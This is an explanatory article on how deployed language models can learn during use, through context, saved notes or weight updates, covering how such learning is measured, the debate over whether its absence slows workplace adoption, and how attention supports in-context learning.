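# Continual and on-the-fly learning in deployed AI models: how it works, how it is measured, and what it means for adoption and self-improvement

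## What it means for a deployed model to learn

Continual learning is the ability of a system to improve over a sequence of tasks by using earlier experience while keeping the abilities it already had. For example, a bookkeeper who joins a firm in January works faster and makes fewer mistakes by March, without losing earlier skills. A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, does this only in part. The numbers that encode what it learned in training normally stay fixed after its developer releases it, so anything it learns on a job is lost unless it is stored elsewhere. On-the-fly learning is the narrower case in which the improvement comes from experience during use, without a training run that people direct.

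### From training to use

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, divides developing such a system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly with chosen examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They alternate between post-training and testing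 until the model meets their specification. They then integrate the model with other software, release the product, and monitor and update it.

Running the finished model is called inference. When someone asks for a travel plan, the network processes the text of the request and produces a plan, but its weights don't change. The model can take into account at one time the text in its context window, made up of the request, any documents, its own earlier replies, and the results of tools it has run. Anthropic describes the window of Claude Code, a programming assistant, as holding "everything Claude knows about your session".

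A session is one continuous interaction that shares a single context window. Within it, a reply can depend on a remark from an hour earlier because the remark is still in the window. When the session ends, the context window is cleared. Finished files stay on the disk, but the user's corrections, the approaches that failed and the reasons for choosing one method over another are lost unless a person or program wrote them down. This is a problem for long projects, which often do not fit into one window. In a blog post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic described agents (systems that act through software tools with little supervision) as working in sessions, each of which "begins with no memory of what came before".

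### Retraining that people direct

Developers can change a model's weights after release by gathering new data, training on it, testing the result and shipping a new version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continual fine-tuning, meaning further rounds of training on a smaller dataset, as a way to keep large models current without repeating pre-training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, overstates the work involved by describing developers as retraining a model on everything it had already learned plus the new material.

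Whether the process is light or heavy, people decide what the model learns, from which data and when. Praise in a chat does not change the weights. Transformer's article describes this as a protection for now, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) treat the same arrangement as a basic defect. They write that deployed AI models learn "essentially nothing" because the field has outsourced learning to human experts. They contrast the model with a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, watch another child use it, or follow a parent's instructions, switching between these as needed. In AI, each of these modes is a separate training method with its own data, and engineers fix the order in advance. A language model first learns by observation, through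 a huge phase of text prediction, and then by action, through a disconnected phase of reinforcement learning.

Dupoux and colleagues attribute the practical harm to domain mismatch, which occurs when a system in real use meets data unlike the data it trained on. A larger training set cannot solve this, because rare cases never run out and the world keeps changing. Fine-tuning for a particular application helps, but it takes considerable human work and is not guaranteed to work. They list three abilities that animals have and current systems lack: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. They propose a controller that would supply all three by directing one component that learns from observation and another that learns from action.

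The paper offers a blueprint and reports no experiment. Its phrase "essentially nothing" is fair as a description of the weights but goes too far as a description of behaviour, since the paper itself allows that users can adapt a model by prompting. It also mentions newer methods that adapt a model while it runs, but it holds them to the very high standard of children learning a whole language and dismisses them as minor variations on a rigid system. The paper estimates that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away, but a firm that only wants its assistant to remember its invoice preferences needs much less than that.

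### Three places to keep a lesson

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the weaker forms of learning by where the system stores what it learns. Their baseline is a frozen system, which handles each query independently, so the same input gives the same distribution of outputs for every user on every day. They then distinguish three levels of learning.

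At the level of the context, information builds up during a session and changes how the system responds, but the effect ends with the session. This happens in any ordinary chat. With an external store, the system can save information outside the model and use it in later sessions. Examples are chatbot memory features, "skills" (saved instructions for a type of task) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the context. At the level of the weights, experience after release changes the system's own parameters, and the change persists. The paper also includes changes to an agent's architecture at this level, such as how the models inside it connect. It describes the context and the store as already in wide use, and changes to the weights as a matter of research.

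A product can combine the levels. It can also keep stored notes or weight updates separate for each user, or pool them for everyone. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new version releases or one-off fine-tuning started by a user as on-the-fly learning, because neither is a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. So the same weight update may or may not count, depending on what triggered it.

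Not everyone would call all three levels learning. Transformer's article reserves the word for changes to the weights and likens a chatbot with a memory feature to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. If learning means that earlier experience improves later work, a note that prevents a repeated mistake counts, and a weight update counts only if later work gets better.

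The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, supplies a notation that covers these cases:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the persistent state, which is what the system keeps outside its weights between sessions, such as notes, memories and skills. The experience e consists of records of actions, tool results, corrections and rewards. The counter n numbers the updates, and U is the procedure that produces the new weights and state from the old ones and the new experience. In a language-model agent, much of that procedure is part of the harness, the software around the model that runs its actions, manages its context and stores its files and memories.

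The context needs a letter of its own, say c, because it changes during a session and then vanishes. (The *Continual Learning Exam* folds it into s when it models a run in detail. Keeping the two apart makes it easier to see what survives.) With a prime to mark a changed quantity, the levels look like this:

| Where the lesson sits | What changes | What remains in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (frozen system) | nothing: (θ, s) → (θ, s) | nothing |
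| Context | only c; (θ, s) → (θ, s) | nothing |
| External store | (θ, s) → (θ, s′) | the note, if the harness loads it |
| Weights | (θ, s) → (θ′, s) | the altered model |

A system that learns in both its store and its weights makes the full move from (θ, s) to (θ′, s′).

### One correction, from Monday to Friday

Suppose a firm uses an assistant to prepare invoices. On Monday an employee points out that the purchase-order number belongs at the top, dates start with the day, and tax goes on its own line. The assistant fixes the draft. On Friday the employee opens a new session and asks for another batch.

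If the assistant learns only in its context, it gets the rest of Monday's invoices right. Friday's session starts with an empty context window and the same θ and s as Monday morning, so the assistant returns to the old layout and the employee has to repeat the correction. Keeping Monday's session open all week would avoid this, but context windows have limited length, and Pacchiardi and colleagues list declining performance in very long contexts among the failures that current models already show.

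With an external store, the model can save Monday's correction as a note. Claude Code does this, and according to Anthropic's documentation it saves several kinds of notes, including corrections from the user. The harness loads the start of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the beginning of every conversation, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. For Friday's invoice to come out right, the model has to judge the correction worth saving, which it does not do in every session, and record it accurately. Friday's work has to take place on the same machine, because the notes are stored locally. The relevant file has to reach the context, and the model has to follow the note, which the documentation describes as context and not as an enforced setting. A change in s therefore acts only through c. The notes are plain text, so an employee who made a mistake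 on Monday can open the file and delete the line.

A system that learns in its weights would run a training step on the correction. On Friday the model would produce the right layout with nothing about invoices in its context, so it would not depend on a note that could go missing. But nobody could remove the correction by deleting a line of text. The training step also changes weights that other tasks depend on, so it may damage earlier abilities. In the worst case it causes catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of old skills from training on new material. And if the provider pooled its updates across customers, one firm's layout might appear in another firm's invoices.

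Human-directed retraining could in principle teach the format too, but someone at the developer would have to find the correction in the records, decide it was worth including, and train and test a new version with it. That Friday would be long past by then, and a developer has little reason to teach a general model one customer's invoice layout.

### Stability, plasticity and concept drift

Plasticity is the ability to learn new things, and stability is the ability to keep what the system has already learned. Continual learning requires both by definition, but improving one can weaken the other. A frozen system is stable but learns nothing, while a system that rewrites itself around the latest correction may lose what it learned before. Friday's invoice in the new layout is evidence of plasticity. It would be evidence of stability if the totals still added up and invoices for a subsidiary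 that never changed its format still looked the same.

Concept drift is a change in the environment that makes part of what a system learned false. Suppose the firm adopts new accounting software in June, and tax moves from its own line into a column. The learner still remembers Monday's correction in full, but part of it is now wrong. Dupoux and colleagues cite this kind of change as one reason why no fixed training set suffices. Stability helped the learner until June, but it now preserves an error in one of the three items. The other two are still correct, including the purchase-order number's place at the top.

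In a store of notes, drift can leave old entries that contradict new ones. Anthropic warns that when users' instructions for Claude Code conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily, and it advises users to remove outdated instructions. The harness also timestamps the assistant's own notes, which gives the model some indication of how current a fact is. Facts stored in weights have no timestamp, and there is no specific place in the weights where an outdated fact can be deleted. Drift also makes forgetting harder to judge. If the assistant stops using Monday's tax line in June, it may have forgotten the lesson or correctly dropped it, and only someone who knows about the new software can tell which.

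### What does not count as learning

Recalling a fact is easily confused with learning. An assistant told on Monday to write the day before the month may repeat that instruction when asked, yet still put the month first on Friday's invoice. The *Continual Learning Exam* argues that tests that question a model about a long history of conversations measure retrieval and reasoning over that history, but not whether the retained material improves later work. It makes a similar point about persistent state. Saved calendar entries and half-finished documents let an agent pick up where it stopped, which is useful, but this does not show that the agent has become more capable.

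Thinking longer can greatly improve a model's performance without any learning from experience. Reasoning systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, use extra computation to work through intermediate steps before they answer. They learn to do this in training, before release. A deployed assistant might work out the correct layout from a stack of old invoices, but if it keeps nothing, it will need as much computation to work it out again next time.

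Trying many times can also look like progress. Suppose an assistant has a 20 per cent chance of getting a difficult invoice right and makes ten attempts, keeping no information from one to the next. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, but the chance on the eleventh attempt is still 20 per cent. If the assistant had seen why each attempt failed and used that information in later attempts, its chance of success would have been higher on the eleventh than on the first, and that increase would be learning. A score that records only whether the assistant succeeded within ten attempts does not show whether it learned.

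Two assistants that score equally on a test taken in a fresh session may differ widely after a month in the same firm, a difference the test does not measure. If assistants were also measured on how they change with experience, buyers could estimate how often staff will have to repeat themselves, and safety teams could estimate how far the system in use may move from the one they examined.

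## Why the lack of learning on the job may hold back adoption

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts long interviews with AI researchers, is the best-known advocate of the view that the lack of learning on the job holds back the use of AI. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that large companies have not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, and that stodgy management is not to blame. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.)

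### Patel's case

Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. His example is his own editors, who became very good by noticing for themselves what his audience responds to and what kind of material excites him. Nobody had to design a training course for each part of their job.

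Language models do not improve in this way, because users cannot give them feedback that lasts. Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips for social media and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they ought to suit a language model, yet he rated the results five out of ten. When he co-wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote them and showed it his versions, its next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

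Patel concludes from this that firms get less out of models than test scores suggest. A model may start out better than an average person at a task, but the person keeps improving. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. But Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then, office tasks should be automated within five years, because data on each kind of task would be valuable and easy enough to collect.

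Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares Patel's starting point. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he argued that people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they rely on continual learning. He compared a future superintelligent system to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows very little and still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Releasing such a system would include a period of trial and error at work.

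### Reading in place of learning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that a model needs months to acquire context as a person does. When Patel raised the example of a video editor on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable system would review Patel's past interviews and edit history, read what viewers write about them, question him and his staff, and then do the job.

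Amodei's main evidence is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context window. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year, and that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves. Patel replied that programming is a special case because the codebase serves as a memory outside the model, which few other jobs have.

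Both may be right. A codebase records most of what an engineer has decided, and often the reasons too. A show's edit history records which passages an editor cut, but it may not explain why one digression was dull and another charming. A job would then depend more on learning when less of an experienced worker's knowledge is written down.

Reading everything afresh also wastes time and computation, even in programming. Snorkel AI, a data company, quotes Asawa, of the Continual Learning Bench test, as saying that a person builds a rough mental map of a codebase after one or two tasks and stops exploring it, while a coding agent explores it again in every session. This has not kept developers from using the agents.

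The amount of text that fits in a model's context also matters. Amodei compares reading a million tokens (fragments of text, mostly a word or less) to days or weeks of human learning. A job that produces 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day would produce 3.75 million in six months, or about 125 working days. Patel spoke of 10 million or 100 million tokens over six months, which would mean 80,000 or 800,000 a day. Models perform worse in very long contexts, which Amodei considers an engineering problem that arises when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

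### Notes, fine-tuning and the saxophone

In Patel's best-known illustration, a student tries to play the saxophone, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play without any practice. No student will play well on the first attempt, however many came before and however good the notes become. Patel repeated the example in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he wrote that AIs cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if they can only pass text files from session to session.

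The saxophone comparison fits skills that are hard to describe, but it fits many office corrections less well. A new student has never held a saxophone, while a language model already has broad skills and may need only a local rule. The invoice layout from the previous section, for example, takes one sentence to state. Patel expects text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering. But he reports that even in software engineering, Claude Code often undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because the harness had compressed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the change.

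*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the kind of preferences Patel wants a model to learn can be handled by memory features and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further, arguing that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes. Its author is "fairly confident" of this, but says the training method that would make memories good enough is an untested sketch.

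Ordinary fine-tuning looks suited to Patel's transcripts, because a show with an archive of raw transcripts and their edited versions has the paired examples that the method needs. Commercial tools are also available. Transformer reports that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. But somebody still has to assemble the examples, run the training and check the result. Patel's complaint is partly about this effort, since he never had to do anything like it for his editors.

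He also calls reinforcement learning a poor match for the deliberate, adaptive way people learn. One could reply that people also learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. On this view, people differ from current models in that they judge their own work more reliably and need far fewer examples. These are differences of degree, which developers could narrow gradually without a new kind of system. Patel considers one way to do this, in which a model turns general feedback into practice problems for itself, but says it "just sounds really hard".

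### Other weaknesses that limit the models

Poor reliability may hold back adoption more than the inability to learn on the job. A model that misreads a request or loses track halfway through a task of several hours fails before memory between sessions can matter. Amodei named computer use as one of the obstacles to deployment. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of that ability, had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in 15 months, but he thought reliability still had to pass a higher threshold.

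Patel answered that he would keep hiring people even if models mastered computer use. By then he rated them at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, one of a group of tasks he had scored at five in June 2025. If his ratings are comparable, the models got better at his work without learning anything from him, and he still did not hand the job over. This gives his argument some support, but it is one employer's impression of a few creative tasks.

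In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path AI is on. He expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and that a true solution to continual learning will be a new type of AI. Lambert also thinks existing models already count as AGI, so he and Patel are partly measuring progress towards different goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also quoted by Transformer, wrote that models stuck at roughly their current level without continual learning could still have a "transformational impact".

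In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) himself offered a rival explanation for the gap between scores and usefulness. He observed that the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. Comparing a model with the median worker would then overstate the model's value, whether or not it can learn.

### Skills built in advance

AI companies buy reinforcement-learning environments, in which models practice skills such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In the same essay, Patel notes that people do not practice every program they might ever need. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this practice is pointless, and if they will not, AGI is not close.

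Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist he met at a dinner, whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so the training would have to be repeated for the next laboratory and then for the next small task, whereas a human assistant picks up such things from a few remarks.

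It might be more efficient to teach a common skill once, before release, than to have every copy learn it at every firm. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Amodei gave a different reason for the reinforcement learning environments when Patel raised the point with him. Early language models generalised poorly when trained on narrow collections of text, and improved once developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei said Anthropic wants the same breadth from reinforcement learning and does not aim to cover every skill.

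The companies' purchases are weak evidence about when on-the-job learning will arrive. A developer that expected it in three years would still train spreadsheet skills now, because customers will pay for them in the meantime. The macrophage example holds whatever anyone expects, since most small local tasks will not be worth the effort as long as each needs its own training run.

### A worked example

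Suppose a firm has 200 similar reports to prepare, and an employee working alone needs 15 minutes for each. An AI assistant can draft a report in seconds, but the employee spends 8 minutes explaining what the report should contain and 10 minutes correcting the draft. If the assistant retains nothing from one report to the next, each report takes 18 minutes of the employee's time, so the firm is better off without the assistant.

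Now suppose the assistant retains what it hears. The first report still takes 18 minutes. Of these, 4 minutes of checking always remain, and the other 14 shrink by 5 per cent with each report, so that report number n takes

4 + 14 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ minutes.

The sixth report is the first to take less than 15 minutes. After the eleventh, the employee has spent less time in total than working alone would have taken.

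Two alternatives don't require the assistant to learn. The employee could spend two hours writing a standing brief that cuts the time per report to 9 minutes. Or the firm could wait for a stronger model that still forgets everything but makes so few mistakes and needs so little explanation that each report takes 6 minutes.

| Way of working | First report | 200th report | Total for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
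| Employee alone | 15 min | 15 min | 50 hours |
| Assistant without retention | 18 min | 18 min | 60 hours |
| The same, with a standing brief | 9 min, after 2 hours of writing | 9 min | 32 hours |
| Assistant with retention | 18 min | 4 min | 18 hours |
| Stronger assistant without retention | 6 min | 6 min | 20 hours |

The assistants with and without retention are equal on the first report but differ by 42 hours over the whole job. The brief recovers 28 of those hours, so good notes are a serious answer to Patel. The stronger model comes within two hours of the one that learns, and it is the only option that saves time for just ten reports. The best option depends on how fast models improve between releases, how often a task recurs and how much of the correction fits in a brief.

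If approving the assistant takes a fixed 25 hours of legal and security work, the standing brief is no longer worthwhile, because it saves only 18 hours compared with the employee working alone. The learning assistant saves 32 hours and the stronger one saves 30, so both are still worthwhile. A manager could therefore be right to give the security review as the reason for not adopting the assistant, even though the decision would have been different if the assistant could learn.

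### What adoption can reveal about the cause

In his December essay, Patel dismisses slow diffusion, the idea that firms need time to adopt a new technology, as "cope". He argues that if models were like human workers on a server, firms would take them on faster than they hire people, because a model can read a company's messages and files in minutes and a copy of a proven model carries none of the risk of a bad hire. He therefore treats revenue as a measure of ability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the revenue of AI companies at about one ten-thousandth of that.

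That estimate was too low. Patel put human wages at $50 trillion in February 2026, and one ten-thousandth of that is $5 billion. Anthropic alone had reached $9–10 billion by the end of 2025, according to Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, but this was still far less than total wages.

Amodei insists that diffusion delays are real, and gives Claude Code as an example. It is easy to set up and is the same product for everyone, but individual developers and start-ups adopt such tools many months before large enterprises, which must first put them through legal, security and compliance checks, justify the spending, and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. The product's inability to learn on the job is the same for both groups, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, and reorganisation is a better explanation.

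One possible reason programming moved ahead of other office work is that the codebase serves as a ready-made memory. But code can also be tested quickly and automatically, and model developers have far more programming text to train on than recordings of people using office software. Because programming has all these advantages at once, we cannot tell from the comparison which of them mattered most.

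Revenue growth is more directly relevant to the argument. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9–10 billion at the end of 2025, with another few billion added in January 2026. Sales growth at that pace shows that firms see substantial value in models that do not learn on the job. Patel's claim is narrower, since he expects such models to do many tasks but not to work as employees. Revenue cannot refute that, because it includes spending on trials and on tools whose users supply the missing context themselves.

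Amodei thinks present methods are enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue. Patel expects hundreds of billions by 2030, along with significant progress on continual learning. Revenue in the hundreds of billions would therefore fit both views, but trillions earned by models that still forget each session would be strong evidence against Patel's.

The evidence on productivity is also hard to interpret. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers worked on code they knew well. They felt faster with AI tools, but their output fell by about 20 per cent. This fits his argument, since the developers had context that the models lacked, but time spent repairing unreliable code could also explain the drop. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic are unambiguous and put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, up from 5 per cent six months earlier.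 However, Anthropic sells such models, and his estimate concerns later models than those in the study.

Surveys of managers have a similar problem, because the person correcting an assistant's repeated mistake may not know whether the harness failed to save the correction, the model ignored a saved note, or the model makes that kind of error at random. Respondents may report all three as a failure to learn. Counts of firms that use AI are also limited, because a firm where a few people use it to draft emails counts the same as one that has handed over a department's work. A more direct test would give comparable teams the same model at the same price, switch retention on for some and off for others, and record how much work each team delegates after several months.

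### What learning would change for buyers

An assistant that learned would also give firms a new reason to hesitate, because it would be harder to replace. Programmers can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's, as the Dwarkesh Podcast essay of August 2026 points out. Once a model has months of experience in a firm, changing supplier would mean losing that experience and training a replacement from scratch, so the supplier could charge more. Patel expects firms to resist this, and AI companies to respond by subsidising customers who allow training on their sessions or by withholding the best models from those who refuse.

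The benefits might also go mainly to large organisations. Providers keep computing costs down by running many requests through the same weights at once, and Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use the hardware efficiently. A large company could generate that much traffic for its own version of the weights, but an individual with a personal version might need over a hundred times as much computation per request. The problem would be much smaller if what the model learned could be stored in LoRA-style additions to a shared model, or in notes.

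### When researchers expect a solution

According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas then predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Others expect it to take much longer.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | even odds by 2032 |
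| Sutskever | November 2025 | a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result | 5 to 20 years |
| Patel | December 2025 | human-level continual learning | another 5 to 10 years |
| Douglas | by January 2026 | continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | during 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | a single model that learns on the job | "good chance" within one or two years |
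| Amodei | February 2026 | an AI editor as good as a human one after six months with the same employer | roughly even odds within one to three years |

Much of the spread in these forecasts comes from different ideas of what would count as continual learning. Amodei lists longer context windows among the possible solutions, so his forecast could come true without any change to a model's weights. Patel expects AI companies to release early, broken versions first, and predicted in December 2025 that one of them would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026. Such a release might count for Douglas without changing Patel's forecast of 2032. In August 2026, Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development.

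None of these forecasts is based on a published trend. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Sutskever for giving a range of years without evidence while admitting that nobody yet knows how to build such a system. Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells language models, and Sutskever's company is betting on a different technical approach, so all three have a commercial interest in their forecasts.

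Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it faces, without catastrophic forgetting. He said that no one had yet demonstrated this. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away. Patel's video editor example suggests a test that is easier to check than either claim. An AI would pass if an employer who had worked with both it and a human editor for six months had no reason to prefer the human.

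## Learning within a session from context and feedback

The invoice assistant improved after Monday's correction through in-context learning, in which material in the context changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same.

### How context changes the output

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers use an operation called attention. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. In each attention layer it multiplies that list by three fixed weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It stores the keys and values of all the tokens so far in what engineers call the KV cache, so it does not have to compute them again. For each new token, the model compares the token's query with the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the stored values. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, write the operation in essentially this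 form:

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ/√d)

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is their length, and the sums run over all tokens up to the current one.

Suppose the assistant is about to write a date. Its query scores 4 against a token in Monday's correction and 2 against a token in the old template. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6 and 7.4, so the correction gets 88 per cent of the weight and the template 12 per cent. Without the correction, the template would get all of it. The three matrices are the same with or without the correction, and only the stored keys and values differ. Each layer of a real model runs many of these operations in parallel, in units called attention heads, then passes the results through an MLP, a block of ordinary network layers.

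### Why this works as learning

Attention explains how a correction reaches the output, but not how a model picks up a new pattern from a few examples. One account centres on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose the text contains B followed by C, and later B again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a head in an earlier layer first adds information about B to the representation of C. At the second B, the induction head uses that information to locate C, and the model predicts C as the next token. These heads appear abruptly during training, at about the time in-context learning sharply improves.

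Researchers test this account by disabling heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a weaker result from disabling only the strongest induction head in small models. The effect was clear in three models and weak in the GPT-2 family, and disabling the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

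Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, dispute that induction heads are the main way a model learns a language task from examples. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a set of examples, replaced one head's output with its average on correct examples, and measured how much this restored the right answer. Disabling function-vector heads badly hurt accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the heads that did both jobs were left intact.

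The findings disagree partly because the studies used different measures. Earlier studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and they speculate that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. All these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards.

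According to a second account, reading examples has the effect of a training step. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews studies in which transformers trained on linear regression came to imitate gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive a more general equivalence. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the context, and δ the change that the context makes to it. The next layer multiplies this output by its weights W. The model would give the same result without the context if W changed by

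ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). The computer never performs this update, and ΔW differs from one token to the next, so nothing remains of it when the context is gone.

The equivalence holds for any text and even for an untrained network, so it cannot by itself show that a model learns anything useful. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to gradient descent is largely algebraic, since any series of additive changes can be written that way. They prove an exact match with a regression algorithm only for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights. The two accounts are compatible because the work on heads describes what the network computes, while the equivalence describes a different computation with the same result.

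### Acting, observing and revising

An agent adds to its own context as it works. Suppose the firm asks an agent to write a script that fills in invoices from a spreadsheet. The agent writes the script, and the harness runs it and returns an error because there is no column called "PO number". The agent opens the spreadsheet, finds the column is called "Order ref", corrects the script and runs it again. Now the script finishes, but a check shows that 3 of 40 totals don't match the ledger, and all three belong to customers who pay in euros. The agent adds the currency conversion and tries again. Each result enters the context as new tokens, so it affects the next attempt in the same way Monday's correction affected the next invoice.

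Feedback is more informative the more explanations it rules out. Suppose a failure has 16 equally likely causes, four in each of four files, and the agent can try one repair at a time. If it learns only that the script failed, it needs 8.5 repairs on average. If the error message identifies the right file, it needs 2.5 on average, and if the message identifies the cause, it needs one. An agent can also produce informative feedback for itself. In *EvoBelief* (2026), when the outcome of an action differs from what the agent predicted, the agent forms a hypothesis, which it can then test with a controlled experiment. The invoice agent got the same kind of clue from the euro totals.

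Feedback should also come early. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, recommends lightweight checks after individual steps, because a check on the finished task reveals an error only after later steps have built on it.

### The memory cost of a long context

The KV cache grows with every token. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take about 330 GB, far more than one AI chip can hold. Computation grows too, since each new token's query has to be compared with every stored key. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a small model on a single Nvidia H100 chip produced 77 times fewer tokens per second at its peak with a 120,000-token context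 than with a 1,000-token one.

Several designs shrink the cache. The example has only 8 key-value heads because it uses one of these designs, grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. With 64 key-value heads, a million tokens would need 2.6 TB. Other designs compress keys and values into a low-rank form, or let each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of constant size. Test-time training does too, but updates that memory with gradient steps during use. Eyuboglu and colleagues say such designs do not recall details as well as ordinary attention.

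One can also compress the cache of an existing model. In the same team's tests, quality dropped quickly once standard methods shrank the cache to less than half its size. Their method keeps the model's weights frozen and trains a small replacement cache for a body of text. The model generates and answers questions about the text, and training adjusts the replacement cache until the model answers as it would with the full text in context. The results matched those with the full text in context, using 38.6 times less memory on average. But the training takes computation in advance, so the method is better suited to a handbook that many people consult than to a conversation that keeps changing.

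### Accuracy falls as the context fills

Even when the cache fits in memory, models use a long context less well than a short one. One reason may be that unrelated tokens take up some of the attention weight. In the date example, if a thousand unrelated tokens each score 0 against the query, each contributes an exponential of 1, and the correction's share of the weight falls from 88 per cent to about 5 per cent.

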